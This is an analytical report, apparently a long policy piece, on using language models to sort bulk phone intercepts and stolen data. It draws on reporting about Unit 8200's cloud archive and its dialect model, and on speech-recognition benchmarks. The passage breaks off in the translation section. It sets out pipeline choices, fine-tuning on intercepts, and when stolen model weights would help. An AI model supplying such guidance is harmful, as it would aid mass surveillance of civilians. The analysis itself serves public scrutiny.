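# Large language models for sorting bulk intercepts and stolen data

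## What spy agencies hold and why most of it is never read

Signals intelligence is the branch of espionage that uses communications such as phone calls, e-mails and text messages, along with the records that networks keep of them. In targeted work, a service picks a person and listens to them. In bulk interception, it collects communications in large volume from a cable, a network or a region before choosing which to read. Part of what it collects is content, the words that people said or wrote. The rest is metadata, which records who called whom, when, for how long and from roughly where.

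Services also steal records stored on other people's computers. A hacker inside a ministry's or an insurer's network can copy millions of personnel files or medical claims in one operation. A large body of records copied in this way is called a trove. The standard example is the background files that intruders took from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. Intercepts and troves make up a service's archive.

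No staff can read a whole archive, so spy agencies rely on triage, which means sorting material so that analysts spend their limited reading time on the most useful parts. For decades they did this with lists of phone numbers, lists of keywords and human listeners. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language, offer another way because they can sort a conversation by its subject, not just the words in it.

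### More material than readers

The people who run these collections have long complained about volume. Eric Haseltine, then research director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main eavesdropping service, warned in a 2004 speech that the agency could be "drowned" by the flood of information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Digital age expanded the NSA’s mission* (2013). Priest and Arkin (2010), in *Top Secret America*, a two-year Washington Post investigation, reported that the NSA intercepted and stored 1.7 billion e-mails, phone calls and other communications every day and sorted a fraction of them into 70 databases. If each analyst reviewed one item every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a single day's intake would take about 590,000 analysts, more than two thirds of the 854,000 people who Priest and Arkin estimated held top-secret clearances in the United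 States at the time.

In August 2013, after the leaks by its former contractor Edward Snowden, the NSA published a paper, quoted by Engadget (2013), that put the internet's daily traffic at 1,826 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The agency said that it "touches" about 1.6% of this traffic and selects 0.025% of that part for review. It calculated the selected share as 0.00004% of the world's traffic, but the correct figure is 0.0004%, or roughly 7,300 gigabytes a day. As plain text, that would fill several million novels, so much of it was presumably video, pictures and automated traffic between machines. Even so, the selected data was probably far more than people could read, and the share that anyone actually looked at must have been smaller still.

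Neither set of numbers includes a count of what went unread. The best public count is old and comes from a different kind of agency. Between 2004 and 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audited the FBI's foreign-language work three times. In *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Fine (2010) said that unreviewed audio from counterterrorism cases had grown from about 8,600 hours in fiscal 2003 to nearly 47,000 hours through fiscal 2008. The FBI disputed this and arrived at 4,770 hours after removing duplicates, recordings from inactive cases or under expired court orders, and English-only audio. Fine accepted some of the deletions, but nobody had verified the result and it covered only one collection system, so he placed the true figure somewhere between the two. The FBI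 could not say where, because its field offices still reported their workloads by hand.

The dispute was over a small part of the material. According to a summary of the 2009 audit by Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties site, the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of its 4.8 million hours of audio, 1.1 million of them from counterintelligence, and had not looked at 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files. It had reviewed all 4.8 million pages of its foreign-language text. *FBI's lack of translators*, a blog post by the translation firm Transpanish, gives the period as fiscal 2003 to 2008 for the audio and 2006 to 2008 for the files and pages. The difference between text and audio is about what one would expect, since a page takes a minute to skim while an hour of talk takes an hour to hear.

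Staffing problems made the backlog worse. Fine told the subcommittee that the FBI had 1,298 linguists in September 2008, forty fewer than in March 2005, and that bringing in a contract linguist took about 19 months. He also said the bureau met its fiscal 2008 hiring target in only two of 14 critical languages. Spread evenly, the 1.2 million unheard hours came to about 920 hours per linguist, or half a year of full-time work. The actual load was uneven, because a Spanish linguist can't work through a backlog in Pashto.

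The FBI built up a backlog even though much of its audio came from wiretaps on people whom investigators already had some reason to suspect, so a good part of the selection was done before recording began. Sorting the recordings still took skill. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) described linguists searching thousands of hours of intercepted calls for the pertinent ones, while the speakers, who may have suspected that someone was listening, used coded words. A service that intercepts in bulk has to do the same sorting without that initial selection.

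Enthusiasts for automation tend to forget that finished reports pile up too. Priest and Arkin found that American analysts were publishing 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored a good part of them. A machine that summarized every unheard call would add to that backlog, so to be useful it has to choose correctly what to discard.

In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that "volume has always been a problem" and that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. His directorate defends networks as well as collecting intelligence, so some of the data he meant is probably computer logs rather than conversations. There is even less evidence about Britain. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence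 Agencies* concludes that the agencies there are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate and pick out key information, but the campaign group acknowledges that this rests partly on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do.

### The calls stored for Unit 8200

The most detailed recent account of a bulk archive concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It comes from a joint investigation published in August 2025 by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects, and moving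 to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, let it keep the calls of millions. The system started working in 2022 and took in millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to the Guardian's version, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025).

"A million calls an hour", the most widely repeated figure, was the project's goal, and nobody has published a measured rate. The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from the company, and Unit 8200's share was unclear. A later Guardian article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*,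 cited several sources who put the archive of calls itself at up to 8,000 terabytes.

By the same conversion, 8,000 terabytes is about 140 million hours of recordings, which would take one person 70,000 years to hear at 2,000 hours a year. The total could well be higher, because the conversion is based on uncompressed telephone sound, which takes up about 58 megabytes an hour. Mobile networks compress speech to around a tenth of that size, so if the unit stored its recordings compressed, the same space would hold several times as many hours.

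An archive can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that the calls often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer described going to the archive for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone and had no good reason to. These uses are lookups, which start with a name and need little triage. Discovery, which means finding a person or plan that no one had thought to look for, is harder, and an unread recording is almost useless for it. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit until 2024, had pushed for wider collection after a wave of knife and car attacks in 2015 by people the security services had never heard of.

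Microsoft has confirmed some of this. The company at first said that it knew of no surveillance of civilians on its services, and the Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message from the company's president to its staff, said that Microsoft's records supported elements of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off certain storage and AI subscriptions. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and was planning to take it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. An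 outside inquiry by the law firm Covington & Burling ended in June 2026 with the same findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) pointed out that the inquiry had a large gap, because neither the lawyers nor Microsoft looked at the stored data, on grounds of customer privacy. The evidence that the storage held phone calls, and for what officers did with them, therefore comes from the journalists' documents and sources.

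### What no model can read

All of this applies only to material that a service can read, and much of what crosses a cable today is encrypted. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp switched on for all its users in 2016, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Most web traffic is encrypted between the user and the website, so the company running the site can read it but someone tapping the line cannot. Language models don't change this, because properly encrypted text looks like random noise. The service can still collect metadata, but that can be limited too. A tap on the cable may show only that a phone contacted WhatsApp's servers at nine in the evening, not whom its owner was writing to.

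The 2010 and 2013 figures predate most of this change, so the readable share of a cable's traffic is probably a good deal smaller now. A service can store what it cannot read in the hope of breaking it one day, but it cannot triage that material until then.

Readable content therefore comes mainly from places where encryption ends. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are encrypted only over the radio link, if at all, and pass through the operator's network unencrypted, so whoever controls the operator can record them. Davies and Abraham noted that Israel has long intercepted calls in the West Bank and Gaza this way, through its control of the telecommunications infrastructure. Agencies can also get readable content from the phones and servers where people keep their messages and files, but they have to steal it, and better encryption in transit pushes them towards stealing data.

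### From a recording to an answer

Several steps turn a stored item into something an analyst can use. Speech to text turns a recording into a transcript, and translation puts the transcript into a language the analyst reads. Extraction pulls names, places, numbers, dates and relations out of free text into a table. Matching links records in different databases that describe the same person. Ranking sets the order in which the analyst reads the items. Questioning lets the analyst query the archive in plain language. Increasingly, the answers come from an agent, a language model that plans its own steps, runs searches and acts on the results with little human direction.

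At least part of this chain has been in use. The Israeli military used Microsoft's tools to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages, and fed the results to its targeting systems, according to a February 2025 Associated Press investigation summarised in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. Unit 8200 has also reportedly built its own language model.

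Different materials enter the chain at different points.

| Material | Speech to text | Translation | Extraction and matching | Ranking | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call in a foreign language | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Foreign e-mail or text message | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scanned document | no, but software must first read the letters off the image | often | yes | yes | yes |
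| Call records (metadata) | no | no | matching only | yes, mostly with ordinary statistics | yes |
| Table from a stolen database | no | little beyond spelling names in another alphabet | matching only | seldom | yes, often with ordinary database queries |
| Encrypted traffic without the key | no | no | its metadata only | its metadata only | its metadata only |

In a call on a bad line, a man might say in dialect that his cousin will bring the car on Thursday. The speech software has to recognize "cousin" and "Thursday" through the noise. The translation has to convey what he means by "cousin", which the dialect may use for any friend. Extraction and matching software has to identify the cousin from his phone number and perhaps a stolen copy of a vehicle register. Even an accurate transcript can't settle whether "car" means a car or is code for something else, and thousands of similar calls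 really are about cars. Ranking this one correctly depends on the other calls the two men made and on who else was talking about Thursday.

A stolen personnel database needs almost none of this work, because its columns already list each person's name, birth date and employer, and software much older than language models can search them. The remaining work is matching its rows to those in other stolen databases.

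The choice of model for each step depends on how mistakes carry forward through the chain and how the volume of material shrinks. If each of four steps preserves 90% of what matters, and the losses are independent, about 66% survives to the end. A name garbled in the transcript is lost to every later step. Speech to text may have to run on every recording, perhaps millions of hours, while only a handful of questions reach the last step. Early steps therefore suit a cheap model that is good enough, and later steps can use a better, more expensive one. A service can change this order, for instance by ranking calls on metadata first and transcribing only the top of the list, but then it never learns what was said in the rest.

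### Whose model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help, permission or knowledge. Some developers publish the weights for download, which makes their models open-weight. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

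Hosted services suit banks better than spy agencies. An agency that sends intercepts to a foreign company's servers has to trust the company not to read them and not to cut off service, and Israel's Unit 8200 ran into the second problem. In 2022, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that laws in France and Germany might lead to orders restricting cloud services to the country. The unit went ahead, and three years later the provider itself disabled the services.

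An intelligence service that wants to run the model on its own machines can use a domestic model, meaning one it can run lawfully and privately at home, whether its own country built it or its engineers downloaded open weights. It can also try to steal a frontier model's weights. No state is publicly known to have run stolen frontier weights on an archive of this kind, so any comparison of the two options has to rely on benchmarks, costs, and what journalists and companies have reported about related uses.

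The comparison also needs a standard. Frontier models beat older and smaller ones on most tests, but that may not matter to a spy service. A domestic model is adequate for a step if a better one would change little of what analysts read or conclude. By that standard, at which steps would a stolen frontier model beat a domestic one?

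## Transcribing intercepted calls and understanding dialect

Transcription errors carry through to every later step, so a stolen frontier model would be worth using here if it transcribed bad recordings much better than a domestic one. Published test results on this vary with the kind of speech.

### From sound to words

Speech recognition software has to separate the speakers, identify the language and turn the sound into text. One model may do all three at once, but each task produces different kinds of errors.

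Separating speakers, or diarization, can be trivial on a phone call because the network carries each side in its own stream. A recorder that keeps the streams apart has one track per speaker. If the recorder mixed them, software has to tell the voices apart by their sound. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual result, a list of segments that each have a start time, an end time, a speaker label and the words. Segments overlap when people talk at the same time. The labels apply only within one recording, so "speaker 0" on Monday and "speaker 0" on Tuesday may be different people.

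An operator can tell the software which language to expect or let it guess, and a wrong guess may produce a transcript in the wrong language. Alibaba says it reduced such errors, particularly in languages with little training material, by training its model on recordings paired with a list of expected languages. A language label doesn't help much with Arabic because it doesn't distinguish between dialects. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) points out that Whisper, an open-weight recognizer from OpenAI that most testers use for comparison, treats every Arabic dialect as the same language.

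Transcription software has an encoder, which cuts the recording into short slices and converts them into numbers that describe the sound, and a decoder, which converts those numbers into words. The simplest decoders spell out whatever letters each slice most resembles. Others contain a language model, which picks each word based on both the sound and the words already transcribed. This usually lowers the error rate, because people mostly say plausible things, but it can also lead the software to output a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

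### Counting the errors

Testers compare the software's transcript with one that a careful human made. They count the words that the software replaced with others (S, for substitutions), the words it missed (D, for deletions) and the words it added (I, for insertions), and divide the sum by N, the number of words actually spoken. The result is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose one man says "my cousin will bring the car on Thursday" and the other answers "good, tell him to come after nine". The software transcribes these 15 words as "my cousin will bring a car on Thursday" and "good, good, tell him come after nine". It has replaced "the" with "a", missed "to" and added a second "good", so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 15, or 20%, even though an analyst would lose nothing.

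If the software instead gets every word right except "Thursday", which it transcribes as "Tuesday", the rate falls to 1 / 15, or 6.7%, but the transcript is wrong about the only thing that mattered. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so it is a rough guide to what a spy agency would lose. It can also exceed 100%. If the line stays open in silence after the call and the software fills the gap with 16 invented words, the rate is at least 16 / 15, or 107%.

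For some languages, testers also use the character error rate, which applies the same formula to letters. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling, so one different letter can make a whole word count as wrong. In *Almieyar*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) tested an older open model on Levantine Arabic, the dialects of Palestinians, Jordanians, Lebanese and Syrians, and found a word error rate of 81% and a character error rate of 31%. An exact keyword search would find little in such a transcript, but a search that tolerates misspellings might still be useful.

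### What makes an intercepted call hard

Telephone networks have traditionally sampled speech 8,000 times a second. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a test set for Ethiopian phone speech, explains that a recording made at that rate holds no sound above 4 kilohertz. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above that limit, which is one reason people spell out their names on the phone. Developers train transcription software mostly on videos, broadcasts and read-aloud sentences that include these higher frequencies, so phone speech differs from most of the software's training data.

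Ordinary callers are also harder to transcribe than professionals. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested software on real customer-service calls in Hindi and Indian English for the Indian company Krutrim. Whisper's error rate in Hindi was 47.2% for the agents, who mostly sat in quiet offices, and 53.2% for the customers, who called from noisier places. Both speakers on an intercepted call are usually in conditions more like the customers'.

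Crosstalk also makes transcription harder when both speakers are recorded on a single track, because the software has to recover two sets of words spoken at once. Most software can't process long recordings until they are cut into pieces. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested systems on 129 hours of role-played English calls in 14 accents and found that most did best when humans had made the cuts. Error rates also varied widely by accent, even for systems with low average error rates.

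Many people switch languages mid-sentence. Sullivan and colleagues' data include a collection of interviews with Egyptian students and teaching assistants, in which 89% of the utterances mixed English into Egyptian Arabic. The collectors were looking for such speech, so everyday calls probably contain less of it.

Dialect causes the errors that matter most to an intelligence service. Arabs grow up speaking a dialect, then learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and read it in the news. Pronunciation varies between towns and the villages around them. *SHAMS*, a test of Levantine Arabic (Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the letter *qaf*, which is pronounced as a catch in the throat in urban speech, a "k" in rural speech and a hard "g" among Bedouin.

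Models that learned mainly from standard Arabic tend to rewrite dialect as standard Arabic, probably because much of the dialect speech in their training data came with captions in the standard language. The meaning often survives. In the examples that Sapirstein and colleagues print, a Lebanese speaker's remark about a very good school kept its meaning in standard Arabic, but other remarks did not. A villager said "no, not only Abu al-Fawz", which is a man's name, and a Meta model set to standard Arabic produced "this is not only victory", because *fawz* means victory. The same model transcribed a Lebanese speaker's mention of peaches from Bikfaya and Nabaa al-Safa as two kinds of bicycle, losing both place names. Whisper changed a Jordanian's question about cutting off his livelihood with his own hand into one about putting it in someone else's hand. All of these transcripts are fluent,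 so an analyst who saw only the text would have no reason to doubt them.

A decoder that contains a language model may keep producing words where the sound is faint or absent, and an archive of phone calls contains plenty of silence. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) reports that Whisper often inserted stock phrases such as "subscribe to the channel" and a subtitler's credit into Arabic transcripts. Whisper presumably learned these from the subtitled internet videos OpenAI trained it on. Sullivan and colleagues recorded error rates above 200% for the fast version of Whisper on several dialects and traced them to output that failed to stop. A filter can delete known stock phrases, but an invented sentence that could belong in the call is much harder to catch.

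Code words are mainly a problem for the later steps, but speech recognition can also get them wrong. A code word is often an ordinary word in a slightly odd place, and a decoder that favours likely sentences may replace it with one that fits better. None of the tests in this section measures how often that happens.

### Error rates on dialect and telephone speech

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, ran a programme called Babel in the 2010s to build keyword search for telephone speech in low-resource languages, which have little text or recorded speech available for training. Its later MATERIAL programme aimed to let English speakers search speech and text in other languages. In 2020 and 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, ran the OpenASR challenge, in which teams built speech recognizers for low-resource languages from as little as ten hours of transcribed speech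 per language.

Anyone can now download a model that covers far more languages than those programmes did, such as Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600. But covering a language is easier than transcribing it well. An earlier Meta model for over a thousand languages had a word error rate of 72.5% in the Levantine test by Sapirstein and colleagues.

Open models make few mistakes on clean, read-aloud sentences in widely spoken languages. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives its 1.7-billion-parameter model (small by current standards) error rates of 3.35% for English words and 2.41% for Mandarin characters on FLEURS, a set of read sentences. The rate rises to 12% on the easier of two Sichuan dialect test sets and 21.6% on the harder one. The older Whisper model did better on a wider FLEURS set of 30 languages, with an error rate of 8.16% against 12.60% for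 the Alibaba model, according to figures reproduced in *Emilia2* (2026).

A commercial model did best in both of the newest Levantine tests. Sapirstein and colleagues compared nine systems on 1,300 clips, about two hours of television dialogue, interviews and conversation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model and not Google's largest, had the lowest word error rate at 27.6%. OpenAI's GPT-Audio had 34.9%, and the best open-weight system, Cohere Transcribe, had 35.5%. Ghahroodi and colleagues recorded new speech in 17 dialects by asking people to describe pictures, so that no model could have trained on it. On the Levantine part, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had an error rate of 33.6%, and the next best system, from the Fanar project in Qatar, had 45.3%. However, Voxtral, a small open model from the French company Mistral, was slightly ahead of OpenAI's model on Gulf Arabic, and an open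 Meta model was ahead on Egyptian.

Neither test includes phone calls that resemble intercepts. The nearest evidence is Sullivan and colleagues' comparison of 14 open models, where the only recordings listed for the dialect of northern Iraq come from a collection of telephone conversations. The best model had a word error rate of 75.5% on that dialect, and Whisper had 135%. The same version of Whisper had a rate of 47.5% on Ghahroodi and colleagues' recordings of Iraqi and Ahwazi speakers describing pictures. The speakers and scoring rules differ, so not all of the gap between Whisper's two rates is due to the telephone, but it is far larger than the gap between any two leading models on the same recordings.

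| Test | Kind of speech | Best commercial model | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapirstein and colleagues | Levantine television, interviews and conversation | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 27.6% | Cohere Transcribe, 35.5% |
| Ghahroodi and colleagues | Levantine picture descriptions | GPT-4o-transcribe, 33.6% | Fanar, 45.3% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Levantine, mixed recordings | none in the test | Omnilingual ASR (7 billion parameters), 23.5% |
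| Sullivan and colleagues | Northern Iraqi, telephone | none in the test | Qwen3-Omni, 75.5% |
| Godambe and colleagues | Hindi customer-service calls | Google's telephone model, 36.9% | Krutrim's own model after training on such calls, 16.6% |

These percentages can be compared only within a row. Software with a rate of 23.5% on one set of recordings may be worse than software with a rate of 27.6% on another.

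### Whether a frontier model takes in sound at all

A thief would not necessarily target the models that lead these tests. OpenAI's entries are speech products separate from its main text model, so a thief who stole that model's weights might not get them. Sapirstein and colleagues included Anthropic's Claude in their text tasks, such as converting Arabic spelling into pronunciation, but used only Gemini and GPT-Audio for tasks that began with a recording. Gemini is the clearest example of a general model that also transcribes well.

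Specialized models can beat general ones by a wide margin. On GigaSpeechBench, a test in seven East and Southeast Asian languages, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1 recognizer had an average error rate of 15.1%, against 27.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.9% for GPT-4o-transcribe. Alibaba ran this test itself, and a Microsoft system beat its recognizer on FLEURS, another benchmark, so the margin may be overstated. Even if the lead were much smaller, a Chinese intelligence service would have little reason to steal a frontier model to transcribe Vietnamese or Malay. Small national models can also do well. *Emilia2* cites a Hindi leaderboard on which a 600-million-parameter model made for Indian languages has a word error rate of 13.2%, about half of Whisper's 26.8%.

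Someone who stole a text-only model could try to attach speech recognition to it. Alibaba built its model this way, joining an audio encoder to its own language model. The encoder needed tens of millions of hours of audio, and the joining stage needed about 20 million more, most of it paired with text. It would be far simpler to run an open recognizer first and give the stolen model the transcript. One result from Sapirstein and colleagues suggests that this loses little accuracy. Gemini had a character error rate of 20.5% when it transcribed speech phonetically straight from the sound, and 18.9% when it first made an ordinary transcript and then converted that text.

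### The language model that Unit 8200 built

Israel's Unit 8200 faced the dialect problem before any of these tests existed. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was building a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the project began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the army set up a team to find uses for the technology. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024 that the team at first imagined software agents that would reread all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next attacker.

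The plan ran into two obstacles. First, OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the unit run the model on an internal, offline system, though the army later used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Second, the models available at the time handled standard Arabic but not the spoken dialects. One source said this was because the internet doesn't hold transcripts of phone calls or WhatsApp chats in the quantity that training requires. Sayedoff told his audience that the unit had wanted a model of "the dialects that hate us", and that it had collected all the Arabic data the state had ever had.

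The unit made progress only after the Hamas attack of October 2023, when specialists from technology companies joined it as reservists. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project. One source said the training data came to 100 billion words. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the investigation, added that the data covered Palestinian and Lebanese dialects and that the unit had also trained the model on the military vocabulary of armed groups. This is the closest the reporting comes to describing an attempt to handle code words.

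KU Explorer (2023), a magazine of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, put the Arabic training data of Jais, an early Arabic model, at 116 billion tokens. Fanar trained on more than half a trillion Arabic words, according to Nature Middle East. The unit's reported 100 billion words is therefore not an exceptional amount of Arabic, but it was unusual for so much of it to be conversation. If all of it had come from phone calls, at 150 words a minute, it would amount to 11 million hours of speech. Some came from text messages and perhaps from older written material, so the true figure is lower, but linguists could still have typed out only a small fraction of it. Software must have made most of the transcripts, and its mistakes will have gone into the training data.

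The sources said the model was meant to answer questions about particular people by quickly searching large amounts of surveillance material. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had gone into use. By then, smaller models were already transcribing spoken Arabic, translating it into Hebrew and sorting the results, so that commanders in the West Bank could read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists. One source described a model that flagged Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking". Another said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

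How much weight these claims can bear depends on who made them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The model exists | Sayedoff's public lecture and three unnamed security sources |
| Existing models failed on spoken dialect | Sayedoff, on the record |
| Industry specialists helped as reservists | Goshen, on the record for his own company; an unnamed source more generally |
| The training data came to 100 billion words | one unnamed source |
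| It was meant to answer questions about individuals | unnamed sources |
| Smaller models already flag people for arrest | unnamed sources |

The Israeli military did not address the specific questions, but said that professionals oversee its use of technology "in order to ensure maximum accuracy". Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, called language models guessing machines whose guesses could incriminate people, and Goshen himself warned that the answers often make no sense. Several intelligence sources worried more about scale than accuracy, because a vague suspicion is often enough to detain a Palestinian without charge, and the software produces many more suspicions.

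Later reporting on the unit's cloud archive shows how much recorded speech the unit went on to accumulate, but any link between the archive and the model is an inference. The technical case for the project has also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Omnilingual ASR now transcribe much Levantine speech without special training. Sapirstein and colleagues cite research in which language models understood dialect but tended to answer in standard Arabic, a tendency that would hardly matter to officers who read Hebrew. If the unit were starting today, it could adapt a ready-made model.

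### Training on one's own intercepts

Fine-tuning adapts an already trained model by continuing its training on material from the task at hand, adjusting its weights to fit. For a speech recognizer, that material is recordings with correct transcripts. If a linguist needs ten hours to transcribe an hour of poor phone speech, 50 hours of recordings take 500 hours to transcribe, about a quarter of one person's working year.

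None of the models that Godambe and colleagues first tried on Hindi calls performed well. Whisper's error rate was 49.2%, and Google's commercial model for telephone speech had an error rate of 36.9%. A small model that they trained from scratch on 50 hours of transcribed calls did better, at 28.9%. They then took 100,000 hours of untranscribed customer-service calls and trained a model to fill in short masked stretches, which teaches it what such speech sounds like without any text. After further training on the same 50 hours of transcribed calls, this model's error rate was 19.0%.

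Finally, the team used software to make more transcripts. Two of their models each transcribed 5,000 hours of customers' speech, and the team kept only the recordings on which the two transcripts differed by less than 20%. That left 550 hours in Hindi and 747 in English. Adding these to the training data lowered the error rate to 16.6% in Hindi and 12.3% in English.

An intelligence service has everything this method needs, including more untranscribed calls than any company could lawfully gather. The service would need to watch for bias, because the recordings on which two models agree are likely to be the clear ones, which leaves the software with little training on shouted or mumbled calls. Linguists would spend their time best on the recordings that the filter rejected.

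### Private recordings or a stronger model

Unit 8200's experience suggests that private data matter more in this work than the strength of the general model. The Hindi results and one row of the Levantine test support that view. Krutrim's recognizer, with under 100 million parameters, beat a Meta model ten times its size by 19.0% to 29.4% after both had received the same 50 hours of fine-tuning. In the Levantine test, a version of Whisper that other researchers had fine-tuned on dialect television had an error rate of 20.3% on rural Palestinian speech, compared with 32.0% for Gemini and 45.4% for unmodified Whisper.

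The rural clips, however, all came from the same television collection as the fine-tuning data, though from different recordings. On the Lebanese clips, which came from elsewhere, the fine-tuned Whisper scored 50.2%, worse than the unmodified version at 45.7% and far worse than Gemini at 27.2%. Fine-tuning on one's own material improves transcription of similar recordings but can worsen it on others. This matters little for a service whose calls keep coming from one network and one population. A service following a new crisis in a new country has no such archive yet, so the stronger general model is the better choice there.

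A better base model also reduces the private data needed. Godambe and colleagues fine-tuned two existing Nvidia models, one English and one Hindi, on the same 50 hours per language. Nvidia had trained the English model on 24,500 hours of transcribed speech, and after fine-tuning it matched the in-house model that had required 100,000 hours of private calls (15.2% against 15.4%). The Hindi model had started from only 2,900 hours and finished more than four points behind. This is the best evidence for the counter-argument, but it also suggests that a stronger base saves private data only in languages it already covers well. The languages of most interest to a service often have little public speech to train on.

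Making a model bigger did not solve this problem for Iraqi phone calls. As Omnilingual ASR grows from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, its error rate on Levantine falls from 27.6% to 23.5%, but on northern Iraqi it rises from 88.5% to 95.2%. These are open models. A frontier model might do better, but nobody in these studies tested one on telephone Arabic.

It is also unclear whether a frontier model would beat the best open one on ordinary Levantine speech, because Sapirstein and colleagues did not test Omnilingual ASR. Both studies include Whisper, which allows a rough comparison. Omnilingual ASR's error rate is 28% below Whisper's in one, and Gemini's is 30% below it in the other, which would make them about equal. But the same method puts OpenAI's two speech models 11% and 37% below Whisper in two different tests, so it is too imprecise to rank models this close.

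A thief who holds a model's weights can fine-tune them on intercepts too, so private data and a stolen model are not strictly alternatives. The theft adds only the difference in performance between a fine-tuned frontier model and a fine-tuned open one. On speech, that difference is probably small wherever a service has a few dozen hours of good transcripts. It may be larger in the first weeks of a new target, before any linguist has transcribed anything.

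Even a real difference in error rate may matter little for some uses. Suppose one recognizer misses 28% of words and another misses 45%. If a call mentions a name once, their chances of catching it are 72% and 55%. If the speakers say the name three times and the errors are independent, the chances of catching it at least once rise to 98% and 91%. In practice the errors are not independent, because software tends to get an unfamiliar name wrong the same way each time. For this reason, Alibaba's recognizer accepts a list of priority words, and the company trained it not to insert them when the audio doesn't support them. An intelligence service can fill this list from its own files.

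## Translating foreign-language material in bulk

An analyst who reads only English or Hebrew cannot use a transcript in Levantine Arabic until it is translated. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank, who was the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, says the agency uses AI for translation, transcription and triage. Her main example is a system that works on public sources, and she gives no error rates. Public tests of translation software are a better guide to whether a stolen model would improve this step.

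### How a language model translates

Before language models, translation software learned from pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, and it could only translate. A language model learns mostly from text in one language at a time and picks up translation from the bilingual material mixed into it. Developers who want a specialist translator then train the model further on sentence pairs.

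An operator gives the language model the foreign text and an instruction, such as to translate it into English and leave phone numbers unchanged. The software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of a word in English, and the model writes the translation one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the source text and the translation so far, and the software picks one of the most likely tokens.

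The model can take in a whole exchange of messages at once, which helps it work out who "he" refers to in the last one. But its preference for likely wording can also displace what the source contains, as it does in transcription. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, gives an example in *Hy-MT3* (2026), the report on its latest translation models. A Chinese headline was about a person called Xia Yuyu, whose name uses the characters for "summer" and "rain". An earlier Tencent model translated it as a sentence about summer rains touching countless hearts. The English is fluent, but an analyst who searched the translations for "Xia" would not find it.

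### Good enough to sort, good enough to act on

Translation software might translate a man's Arabic message to a friend, "My mother's brother won't cross before the fifteenth," as "My uncle will cross before the fifth."

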